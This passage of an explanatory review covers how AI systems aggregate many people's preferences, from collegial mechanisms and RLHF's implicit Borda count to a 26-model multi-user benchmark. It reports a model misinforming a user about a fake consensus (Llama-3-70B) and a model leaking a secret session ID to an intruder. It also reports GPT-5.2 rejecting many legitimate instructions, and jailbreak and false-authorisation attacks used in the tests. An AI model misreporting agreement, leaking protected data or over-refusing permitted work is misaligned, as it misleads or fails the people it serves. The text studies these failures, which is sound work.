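They turn this idea into what they call a collegial mechanism, in which the people obtain a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions. Person *i* then chooses a demonstration to maximise

β × (own reward from the demonstration) + (expected reward from what the robot does afterwards),

where β is the weight on the person's own results.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each pick one dish and eat it every day for a trial period. An assistant then orders one shared lunch for all three, choosing the most popular dish, with soup winning any tie. β is the number of trial lunches per shared lunch. Ana picks soup and Ben picks pasta. Curry is worth 3 to Carla, pasta 2 and soup 0. If she honestly picks curry, there is a three-way tie and she gets soup at the shared lunch. If she picks pasta, pasta wins and she gains 2 at the shared lunch, but she loses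 1 at every trial lunch. She gains overall by lying only if β is less than 2.

The general result applies when rewards are whole numbers from 0 to *M*. A person who gives any demonstration other than their best loses at least 1 in direct reward, which counts as β. The robot can give them at most *M* in return, so if β is greater than *M*, nobody can gain by misleading the robot, whatever learning method it uses. In the lunch example *M* is 3, so a four-day trial is long enough for any set of preferences and any way of choosing the shared dish.

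The December paper defines *M* as the largest reward for a single step. For demonstrations of several steps, the argument works only if *M* is the largest reward for a whole sequence, because the robot can do something for the person at every step. With forty steps worth up to 3 each, β would have to be above 120. The argument also has a gap when two demonstrations are equally good for someone. If Carla likes curry and pasta equally, she can still choose between them tactically, although neither choice would misrepresent her favourite.

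If rewards don't have to be whole numbers, β must exceed *M*/γ, where γ is the smallest difference between anyone's best result and their next best. For example, if pasta is worth 2.9 to Carla, the guarantee requires more than 30 trial lunches. The requirement also grows when the robot's later decisions affect people for longer. If the assistant uses the trial to choose 100 shared lunches, the original requirement of more than 3 trial lunches becomes more than 300.

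In the July paper, people choose again each day, and the robot takes each person's most frequent choice as their vote. Carla needs to eat pasta on only about half the days to mislead the robot, so the trial must be about twice as long for the guarantee to hold.

Even a smaller β reduces the temptation to vote tactically. Fickinger and colleagues consider three voters and three alternatives, where each voter's values for the alternatives add up to 1 and a random draw breaks ties. Suppose the alternatives are worth *x*, *y* and *z* to Carla, from best to worst. A tactical vote can help her only if one of the other voters votes for her second choice and the other for her third. An honest vote then leads to a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average, while a vote for her second choice makes it win and gives her *y*. She gains by lying if *y* is more than 1/3, which is true for one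 third of all possible values.

If β is 1, Carla also receives the alternative she votes for. Honesty is then worth *x* + 1/3 and lying is worth 2*y*. With worths of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, she would have lied before, but now honesty gives her 0.83 and lying gives her 0.8. The share of worths for which lying can benefit her falls from 1/3 to 1/9. The July paper gives 1/9 as the share that demonstrating removes, but the calculation gives 2/9. In the December paper's grid simulation, the strategic person became honest only when β was above 100, and social welfare then rose significantly.

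### A natural cost instead of a tax

The Clarke tax charges a voter for the harm that their vote does to others. In a collegial mechanism, a liar instead gets a worse result, and the size of that loss doesn't depend on how much the lie harms anyone else. This makes the loss a cruder deterrent than the tax. It may be far larger than necessary for a harmless lie and, if β is low, too small for a damaging one.

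In return, the mechanism avoids several problems of the Clarke tax. It collects no money or points, so no surplus has to leave the group. If β is above *M*, it also protects against coalitions, which the Clarke tax doesn't, because a member who gives a misleading demonstration loses more than the robot can give back. Somebody would have to compensate that member from outside the mechanism. A person with several accounts is still a problem because they can demonstrate their true favourite several times. Fickinger and colleagues mention Tay's flood of messages but concentrate on exaggeration.

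The approach also requires demonstrations that matter to the people who give them. Carla has to eat the lunch she chooses, but typing a request for a Wednesday meeting does not itself affect her. For an assistant that learns only from what people tell it, β is close to zero and Gibbard's theorem applies again. The same is true when people rate a language model's answers to influence its training.

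### Learning more than everyone's favourite

Even an honest demonstration may give the robot too little information. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Ana and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to Ben. The middle option has the largest sum, 0.8, but neither would demonstrate it. In the Clarke vote, both would have reported what the middle option was worth to them.

The July paper proves this difference between serving one person and serving several. If a single person always chooses their best option, the robot can copy that choice and lose nothing. With several people, in some cases a robot that watches for a while and then settles on one option loses welfare in every later round, however long it watched.

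Both papers propose a procedure that gets people to reveal their whole ranking. In each round, everybody chooses an option, and the robot carries it out only if that person hasn't had it before. People who prefer to get good things early will therefore work through the options from best to worst. An option scores 1 point when somebody chooses it in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. After each round, the robot has a small chance of stopping and picking an option completely at random, set so that this happens half the time overall. Otherwise, the robot draws an option at the end with probability proportional to its score.

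Gibbard's theorem allows this lottery because drawing an option by score is the same as drawing one person and then a place on that person's list, with higher places more likely. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the best possible welfare is at most *C*√(*m* log *m*) times what the procedure achieves on average, where *m* is the number of options and *C* is a constant. The result assumes that the values each person assigns to the options add up to the same total for everyone.

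The worths for the meeting don't meet that condition, but they give an idea of how much value the method loses. Monday, which has the largest sum, scores 2.25 points out of 6.25, so the robot picks it about 31% of the time. It picks Thursday, which everyone likes less than Wednesday, about 19% of the time. The average sum is 15.6 points. Choosing a day completely at random would give 15, and an honest Clarke vote gives 20.

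## Training a language model on the preferences of many people, 2023 to 2026

Developers also train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude on data from many people, mostly comparisons rather than demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, to predict the raters' choices as well as possible. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that raters prefer answer *a* to answer *b* with probability σ(s(a) − s(b)), where s is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Finally, the developers adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. The formula treats the comparisons as if one somewhat erratic person had made them all. If the raters want different things, each answer still gets one score, so the fitting combines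 their preferences by some rule, whether or not anyone chose it.

### The reward model counts wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identified the voting rule that a reward model implicitly applies when it is trained on many people's preferences. They call anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the data "hidden context". This usually includes the rater's identity, because developers pool the comparisons anonymously. They proved that, with unlimited data in which every pair of answers appears equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their average chance of winning a comparison. This gives the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an alternative one point for every alternative they rank below it.

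The proof uses the fact that when the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An answer with a higher score than another has a better predicted chance against any given opponent, so it must have won more often.

Suppose five raters compare a detailed answer, a short one, and a copy of the short one with a typo, and each rater always picks the answer they value more.

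| Answer | Worth to each of three raters | Worth to each of the other two | Sum | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 10 | 3 | **36** | 60% |
| Short | 5 | 5 | 25 | **70%** |
| Short with typo | 4 | 4 | 20 | 20% |

The detailed answer has the largest sum, and three of the five raters prefer it to either alternative. But the short answer gets the highest score, because it wins 40% of its comparisons with the detailed one and all of those with its own flawed copy. The best-fitting scores are 1.24 for the detailed answer, 1.55 for the short one and 0 for the flawed copy. These scores predict that raters prefer the short answer to the detailed one 58% of the time, but they actually did so 40% of the time. Without the flawed copy, the detailed answer would have won. A losing option can therefore change the winner, a problem the 1994 meeting scheduler avoided by capping each rating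 separately.

The Borda count also ignores how much people care, so the answer it ranks first may not be the one worth the most to people in total. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the students who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving extreme preferences full weight could also be dangerous. The reward model does rank answers by average worth if differences between raters act like the same kind of random noise on every answer.

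They also tested a case in which the hidden context was the instructions given to raters. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged half of the pairs of answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They tested reward models trained on this data with jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on the helpfulness data and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

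Their remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer and to judge the answer by the low end. One version of this reduced the figure to 13.4%. It predicted which harmless answers raters found more helpful with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The range makes disagreement visible, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always rank answers by average worth, even with unlimited data.

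### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how large this loss can get. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best possible average worth to the average worth the method achieves. Each answer has a worth u between 0 and 1 to each rater. Raters sometimes make mistakes, and prefer answer *a* to answer *b* with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))). The number β is the same for all raters, and the higher it is, the more reliably they pick the answer they like better.

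If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

If nothing restricts how far training may move the model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper limit for unrestricted RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
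| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable raters make the problem worse, because raters' mistakes help show how strong their preferences are. The weaker a person's preference between two answers, the closer their choice is to random. If everyone always picked their favourite, a slight preference would look the same as a strong one.

An example with β = 5 shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 2.47% of the raters value one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining raters value that answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. The minority almost always picks its favourite, and the majority picks against it only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel out, so every pair of answers splits the raters evenly. The minority's favourite has an average value of 0.0247, compared with about 0.0098 for each other answer, but it can't be identified from the data. If there are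 many answers, a guess will rarely find it.

RLHF can do much worse when training has to keep the model close to its starting point, as it usually does. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Their proof uses three answers, and a version with β = 5 works as follows. For 97% of raters, *c* is worth 1, *a* is worth 0.2 and *b* is worth nothing. For the other 3%, *b* is worth 1 and the other two are worth nothing. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve *c*. Against *c*, *b* wins 3.6% of the time and *a* wins 3.2%, so *b* gets the higher score. If the starting model hardly ever produces *c*, training in effect chooses between *a* and *b*, and it chooses *b*. But the average worth of *b* is only 0.03, compared with 0.194 for *a*, and raters comparing the two directly would prefer *a* 71% of the time.

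A different training method, Nash learning from human feedback, avoids this mistake. It looks for a mix of answers that would not lose, on average, when raters compare it with any other mix that training could reach. It would choose *a* here and the detailed answer in the earlier example. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum, however far the model is allowed to move from its starting point. These results cover worst cases, so they don't show how much any particular chatbot loses, but they are a reason to prefer Nash learning when raters disagree.

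### Raters who try to steer the model

The discussion so far assumes that raters are honest, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can gain by lying under the Borda count. In the example with five raters, suppose two of the three who like the detailed answer best claim to prefer the flawed copy to the short answer. The short answer then wins only 50% of its comparisons, and the detailed answer gets the highest score. This lie happens to produce the largest sum, but lies can just as easily reduce it.

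Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied how to get raters to judge honestly without paying them. In their model, an answer has several known features, and its worth to a rater is a weighted sum of them. Each of *k* raters judges *n* given pairs of answers, and may judge them using weights other than their true ones. The developer wants to maximise the average worth to the raters.

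Suppose Ana cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth. One answer scores 0.5 on both features, and another scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both people choose honestly, a method that maximises the estimated sum of the answer's worth to each of them picks the first answer, which totals 1 against 0.75. If Ana instead chooses as though she disliked warmth as much as she likes detail, the first answer appears to be worth nothing to her. Its total falls to 0.5, so the method picks the second answer, and Ana gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one rater exaggerates the importance of a feature that nobody actually cares about, and the average worth falls almost to zero.

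They then prove that with *k* raters, any truthful method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the best possible average worth. That is a third for three raters and 1% for a hundred. The proof uses Gibbard's theorems, which show that the only truthful methods are dictatorships, choices between two fixed options, and lotteries over these. Suppose every rater has a different favourite worth 1, all of them value the same second choice at 0.99, and everything else is worth almost nothing. Following one rater gives a total of about 1, while the shared second choice would give 0.99*k*. For methods that use chance, the bound requires many more possible answers than raters. With only three possible answers, picking one at random would already achieve a third of the best total on average. A language model can write so many different answers that this requirement is hardly a restriction.

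To get around the bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can adjust each feature independently, so that more detail never costs any warmth. Their method then has three steps:

1. It estimates each rater's weights from their comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, it takes the median of the raters' weights.
3. It picks the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

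If the estimates were exact, the sign of the median would decide whether the model should have more or less of a feature. This is a majority vote between two options, so nobody could gain by lying. With estimated weights, a rater can gain at most an amount proportional to √(*d*/*n*), ignoring logarithms, where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per rater. Quadrupling *n* halves this bound. The bound also depends on how well the given pairs cover everything the model might do. Ana's lie would still work in the example above, because she and Ben had only two answers to choose from and the more detailed one was less warm.

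The bound on the method's loss of average worth has two parts. One is proportional to √(*d*/*k*) and shrinks as more raters take part. The other is proportional to *k*√(*d*/*n*), so to keep it from growing, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons whenever the number of raters doubles. The paper has no experiments that show how many comparisons this would take in practice.

The first part of the bound also seems to require that preferences are spread symmetrically around their average. Suppose 70% of people have a weight of −0.1 for humour and 30% have a weight of 1. The average is 0.23, so a humorous model would be best. But the median stays at −0.1 however many raters there are, so the method removes the humour. The median rule for meeting times had the same weakness.

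### Charging groups for their influence

Payments can make honesty optimal without giving up the largest sum. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply the VCG idea to a provider that trains one model for several groups, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals in a city. Each group reports its number of members and a reward model that represents their preferences. The provider chooses the language model with the largest value of

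Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ − D,

where wᵢ is the size of group *i*, vᵢ is the average reward its members get from the model's answers, and D is a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Without payments, almost every group can gain by lying. If a group gives every answer at least some reward but likes some better than others, it benefits from understating its reward for its least favourite answer, whatever the other groups report. The remedy is to charge each group the amount by which its participation lowers the rest of the objective, meaning the other groups' rewards minus the penalty. Reporting its size and preferences honestly is then a dominant strategy for each group. No group loses by taking part if, as Sun and colleagues assume, rewards are never negative and a group that stays out gets nothing.

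They tested this with Llama-2 7B, an open language model from Meta, in simulations with two groups. In one test, one group valued harmless answers and the other valued humorous ones. A group could get a model it liked better by exaggerating its size or its differences from the other group, but the payment outweighed the gain in every case.

They also simulated three groups that valued helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The table shows two of these simulations, one where the first group reports its size honestly and one where it exaggerates. The payment is the group's reward minus its net benefit.

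| True sizes | Size claimed by the first group | Its reward | Its payment | Its net benefit | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 2.66 | 2.09 | **0.57** | **3.08** |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 4, 5, 3 | 4 | 1.05 | 0.62 | **0.43** | **6.94** |
| 4, 5, 3 | 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

The penalty for lying can be small. In the first simulation, the group loses only 0.07 by doubling its claimed size. A group that isn't sure how the provider will use its report might not notice the difference.

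Calculating the payments takes a lot of compute, because the provider has to find out which model it would have trained without each group. With ten groups, that means ten additional training runs. In the experiments, Sun and colleagues avoided this by choosing from a fixed list of models, which they made by blending models each trained for a single goal. They also suggest comparing the final model with versions saved during training. This takes almost no extra compute, but a group's report influences which versions exist, so honesty is no longer certain to be optimal. Alternatively, the provider can start a separate training run without the group and stop it early. Honesty then remains optimal, but the provider may end up paying the group.

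Errors in measuring a group's preferences matter less. If the measured rewards are off by at most ε, a group of *w* members can gain at most 2*w*ε by misreporting its preferences. The usual limits of VCG still apply, including vulnerability to collusion between groups and the restriction to weighted sums.

### One model or several

All the methods above are for finding one model that serves everybody. Chatbots with user accounts don't need this, because they can give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the simplest argument for doing so. Suppose half of the users value one answer at 1 and the other at 0, and the other half do the reverse. Giving everyone the same mix of the two answers has an average value of 0.5, while giving each user the answer they like has an average value of 1. In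 the college example, the chatbot could tell low-income students about the Pell Grant and leave it out for the others.

Giving each group its own model also removes much of the reason to lie about preferences. If a group's members agree, a false report can only make their model worse for them, so they are in the same position as the single human in an assistance game.

The main practical difficulty is that groups overlap. A user may be a nurse, a parent and a beginner at programming, but can receive only one answer at a time. Training a separate model for every combination of *K* groups could require 2ᴷ models, more than a thousand for ten groups, and each would have little data. Brodkey and colleagues instead train one model that takes a user's group memberships into account. They prove that with enough comparisons, each group's distortion is no worse than the minimum that Gölz and colleagues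 found for the population as a whole. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is larger when groups are small. Reaching the same accuracy for a group with 1% of users as for one with 10% takes about ten times as many comparisons in total.

If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the model is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1, so almost nothing is lost. Dividing people into groups unrelated to their preferences doesn't improve the guarantee. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the method used one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning with one mix for everybody. A mix chosen for that group alone would therefore have served it 28% better than Nash learning did, but only 8% better than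 the new method did. Choosing a coffee is a much smaller problem than writing an answer, and the analysis assumes that people compare honestly.

One argument for a single model is cost. Sun and colleagues argue that separate training for every group is often too expensive and may raise privacy concerns, and that groups with the same core values don't need it. Brodkey and colleagues' method reduces the cost but requires knowing which groups a user belongs to, both in training and in use. For the Pell Grant, that would mean knowing a student's family income.

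A stronger argument is that the answer may affect other people. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) counts the people an AI system affects, as well as its users and developers, among those it can fail. A model trained for one group could please every member by helping them at the expense of outsiders, and the comparisons wouldn't reveal the harm. LaCroix concludes that deciding whose interests count is a governance question that technical design can't settle. Developers can combine both approaches by setting common limits on harm to others and allowing separate answers on matters of taste. But separate answers don't help with shared decisions. Even if Ana, Ben and Carla each have an assistant with the tone they like, they still need to meet on the same day.

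### Worths, payments and alternatives

Ephrati and Rosenschein assumed that agents could state their worths in a common unit. Raters usually state no numbers, so Gölz and colleagues get a common unit by assuming that everyone's worths lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone makes mistakes at the same rate for a given difference in worth. Under the second assumption, if Carla makes fewer mistakes than Ana only because she is more careful, Carla's preferences will look stronger than they are.

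Sun and colleagues scale every group's rewards so that either the largest reward or the sum of all rewards is 1. This gives a member who hardly cares as much influence as one with a lot at stake. The scaling can also encourage misreporting, because the payments make honesty the best strategy only if a unit of scaled reward is worth the same amount of money to everyone. A group that would pay twice as much for that unit does best to claim twice as many members as it has. Users of the 1994 scheduler could gain by misreporting for the same reason.

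Payments are realistic when organisations buy a shared model, since the organisations have to divide the cost anyway. Payments make less sense for raters, who typically work for the developer or are ordinary users. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, so they accept other restrictions instead.

The worst-fitting assumption is that everyone votes on a known list of alternatives. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports Dai and Fleisig's objection that elections have separate candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of related texts and changes as the developers collect data. Raters see only a small sample of these texts, often written by an earlier version of the model. The sample influences the result, as when the answer with the typo made the short answer win. In 1991, the agents' own goals determined which states went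 on the ballot, but here the developer chooses the prompts and the model that writes the answers, and so has some control over the outcome even if every rater is honest.

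## Assistants that answer to several users at once, 2024 to 2026

A language model in everyday use also takes instructions from several parties in a single conversation. Its developer trains it to follow certain rules, the company that built a product on it adds its own, and one or more users write to it. Developers settle conflicts between these parties mainly by ranking them.

### Ranked principals

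OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update as recent as August 18. OpenAI (2025) says it ranks instructions because its general goals are too broad to settle what a model should do when those goals conflict. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has an authority level, and the model should follow the higher one if two conflict. A few rules, such as the ban on helping anyone make a bomb, outrank anything a developer or user can write. Others are defaults that rank below a user's instructions. For example, a user's request for a roast generally overrides the default policy against abuse.

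Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* names three types of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, treating an operator like a fairly trusted employer and a user like a fairly trusted member of the public. But this is "not a strict hierarchy". Operators can't override some of the things users are entitled to, and an operator that asks for something clearly harmful loses trust.

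Under a strict ranking, the first party would get what it wants, the second would choose among whatever the first left open, and so on, so at least nobody would gain by misstating a preference. This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem because it is a form of dictatorship. People can still gain by claiming a higher rank than they have, and Anthropic tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

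But Ana, Ben and Carla are all users, so this ranking doesn't tell the assistant which day to book. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, describes a tie-breaking rule for instructions at the same level, in which explicit ones beat implicit ones, and then later ones beat earlier ones. Following the later instruction makes sense when one person changes their mind, but with three people it would favour whoever wrote last. If Ana asked for Monday and Carla then asked for Wednesday, the assistant would choose Wednesday, and it would switch back to Monday if Ana repeated her request.

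An operator can fill the gap by giving the assistant a rule, such as following the project leader or picking the day with the highest total. Somebody still has to choose that rule, and the ranking only ensures that the assistant follows it.

The assistant also has to work out who its principals are. When Claude translates for one person, Anthropic doesn't count the other speaker as a principal. Claude should be honest and considerate toward that speaker, but it doesn't have to follow their instructions or represent their interests in a negotiation. In a group chat, it may be hard to tell whether the assistant works for Ana alone or for all three.

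### Testing 26 models on given rules

Yang and colleagues tested how well language models follow rules of this kind. Their assistant has to choose the action *a* with the largest value of

Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a), for a in F,

where Uᵢ(a) is how good the action is for user *i*, wᵢ is that user's weight, and F is the set of permitted actions. Two kinds of rule limit F. The assistant may not satisfy a request at the expense of a conflicting one from somebody with more authority, even if that would increase the sum. It also may not reveal private information to anyone without permission to see it.

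Each test fixes the weights in advance, outside the model, so Yang and colleagues measure whether a model follows a rule it is given. They leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work.

None of the chat interfaces they used had separate roles for different users. They therefore put everyone's messages into the single role for "the user" and labelled each message with the sender's name. They ran three tests:

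- *Conflicting instructions.* Between 2 and 10 colleagues, each with a stated level of authority, give the model instructions. In 304 scenarios, the model has to decide which to accept. In another 1,298, it has to carry them out, for example by writing a report of under 100 words.
- *Access control.* In 216 scenarios, the model guards a resource such as a salary database and has a list of the people who may see it. Others try to get in by claiming false authorisation, applying pressure or playing a role.
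- *Meeting coordination.* In another 216 scenarios, the model has to find a time that works for every required participant. In half of them, people state their availability at the start. In the rest, the model has to ask.

The score for accepting instructions is F₁, which is twice the correctly accepted instructions divided by the sum of those the model accepted and those it should have accepted. A model that accepts four of the five instructions it should accept, plus one it should not, scores 2 × 4/(5 + 5) = 80%. "Privacy" is the share of unauthorised people who learn nothing, and "service" is the share of authorised people who get what they ask for. All scores are percentages.

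| Model | Accepting | Carrying out | Privacy | Service | Meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | **80.1** | **90.5** |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | **97.3** | **93.4** | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.1 | 86.6 | 94.9 | 78.2 | 67.1 | 82.8 |
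| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.6 | 92.2 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 73.1 | 82.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | **97.5** | 62.5 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.1 | 83.9 | 88.7 | 90.6 | 52.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.5 | 87.8 | 98.6 | 60.3 | 53.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.5 | 85.7 | 97.0 | 72.8 | 68.4 | 78.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 71.4 | 80.3 | 89.4 | 89.0 | 47.4 | 75.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.1 | 70.2 | 88.8 | 85.1 | 47.6 | 75.0 |
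| Qwen3-30B | 73.2 | 66.9 | 92.6 | 89.7 | 47.5 | 74.0 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 68.2 | 88.4 | 99.6 | 60.1 | 49.0 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 95.9 | 57.9 | 64.4 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | **100.0** | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.1 | 54.6 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 58.9 | 71.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 83.2 | 61.0 | 89.1 | 88.3 | 36.9 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.8 | 70.1 | 92.3 | 61.1 | 41.1 | 70.7 |
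| Qwen3-4B | 83.8 | 57.9 | 91.3 | 78.4 | 42.1 | 70.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.1 | 87.4 | 84.7 | 90.1 | 48.5 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 84.3 | 68.2 | 87.4 | 54.9 | 48.9 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5 | 57.9 | 96.7 | 64.4 | 33.1 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 54.2 | 34.5 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 22.9 | 57.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.0 | 52.5 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 32.2 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

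The best recent models choose between conflicting instructions almost perfectly, but newer models haven't always done better. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5% at accepting the right instructions, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.9%. GPT-5.2 scored low mainly because it rejected more than half of the instructions it should have accepted.

The average can also hide a poor trade-off. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never reveals a secret, but it fails about 40% of the people entitled to the information. Privacy also tends to weaken as a conversation goes on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% in the tenth. In one transcript, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave away a secret session ID while repeatedly telling an intruder that direct access to a vault was prohibited.

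Scheduling meetings is the hardest test, and even the best model fails a fifth of the time. In one failure, Llama-3-70B tried to book a meeting of six people for Wednesday at 10:30. Rupert replied that he could only do 11:00 or 14:00, and Oliver said he could do 11:00 or 13:00. Both could do 11:00, so the obvious next step was to ask the other four about that time. Instead, Llama announced a consensus on 10:30 and told Rupert that the time worked for him too.

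To test whether scheduling itself was the problem, Yang and colleagues gave four of the models the same constraints through a single organiser, who answered for everyone from their calendars. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2 went from 63.0% to 94.4% when it had all the information from the start. The models can evidently find a common free slot, but they do so less often when they have to keep track of several people who speak for themselves.

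The effect of other users on access control is less consistent. GPT-5.2 leaked no secrets when several users were present, but leaked them in 32% of conversations when alone with an attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, protected secrets better when alone with the attacker. All four models served authorised users better when nobody else was there.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether models would defer to job titles instead of the authority levels they were given, by giving the most junior person the highest authority. Three of the four models did as well as before, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower.

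Another language model played the users in the access and meeting tests, and using a weaker model for this lowered scheduling success by 3 to 28 points. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often an assistant would fail in a real office.

### Availability and exaggeration

In the meeting test, simulated users say when they are free and which of those times they prefer, so the model mostly collects constraints. The scheduler that Ephrati and colleagues designed in 1994 instead collected the number of points each time was worth to each user.

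This makes it easy to exaggerate in the newer setting. Suppose Carla falsely tells the assistant that she can't make Monday or Tuesday. Only Wednesday and Thursday remain, everybody prefers Wednesday, and she gets her favourite day without giving anything up. The assistant has succeeded, judged by what people said about their availability. Yang and colleagues describe no test in which a participant bluffs about a meeting, although their access test does include liars.

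The same trick would fail in the 1994 scheduler because the company's system would show that Carla was free. She could overrate Wednesday instead, but the Clarke tax would usually deter her. That protection required everyone to rate every slot, and the scheduler could not ask Rupert whether he could move his system maintenance.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine handles several people's opinions without asking them for numbers. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues introduced it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people can reach agreement through free and equal discussion. It works as follows:

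1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a statement.
5. The members criticise it, and the machine uses their criticism to write and select a revised version.

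The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. A draft that beats each of the others by majority wins. If three drafts beat each other in a cycle, the method in effect ignores the narrowest majority.

Like the Borda count, the Schulze method ignores how strongly people feel. In the meeting example, it would pick Monday from the four days however bad that day was for Carla. But the machine could also draft a new option, such as "Monday this time and Wednesday next time", which might suit all three better than any single day. The 1991 generator could only combine conditions that the agents had declared.

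The experiments had 5,734 participants in total. In one experiment, a randomly chosen member of each six-person group acted as mediator and wrote statements for the others, who preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. This modest advantage was over ordinary participants, so it doesn't show how the machine would compare with professional mediators. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. The researchers also found that revised statements incorporated dissenters' criticism while keeping to the majority's position. They then repeated the procedure in an online citizens' assembly that mirrored the UK population and got similar results.

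Bakker and colleagues had built a forerunner in 2022. In one test, they secretly left some members' opinions out when they generated a statement, and those members were more likely to disagree with it. This helps to show that the statements respond to individual opinions and aren't just vague enough for anyone to accept.

Participants could exploit the same sensitivity by exaggerating. Nothing in the experiments depended on the final statement, so participants had little reason to misrepresent their views. If a council turned the statement into policy, someone who wanted a moderate increase in spending might be more likely to get it by asking for a huge one. Gibbard's theorem gives no reason to expect the Schulze method to prevent this, and the machine doesn't charge participants for influence.

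Melanie Garson, who studies conflict resolution at University College London, pointed out when the results appeared that some minorities may be too small to influence a statement that affects them disproportionately. She also noted that the procedure doesn't let participants explain their feelings to each other. Tessler acknowledged that the machine doesn't check facts or keep a discussion on topic. In a German survey experiment, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) found that respondents were less willing to join a discussion when they learned that AI would facilitate it.

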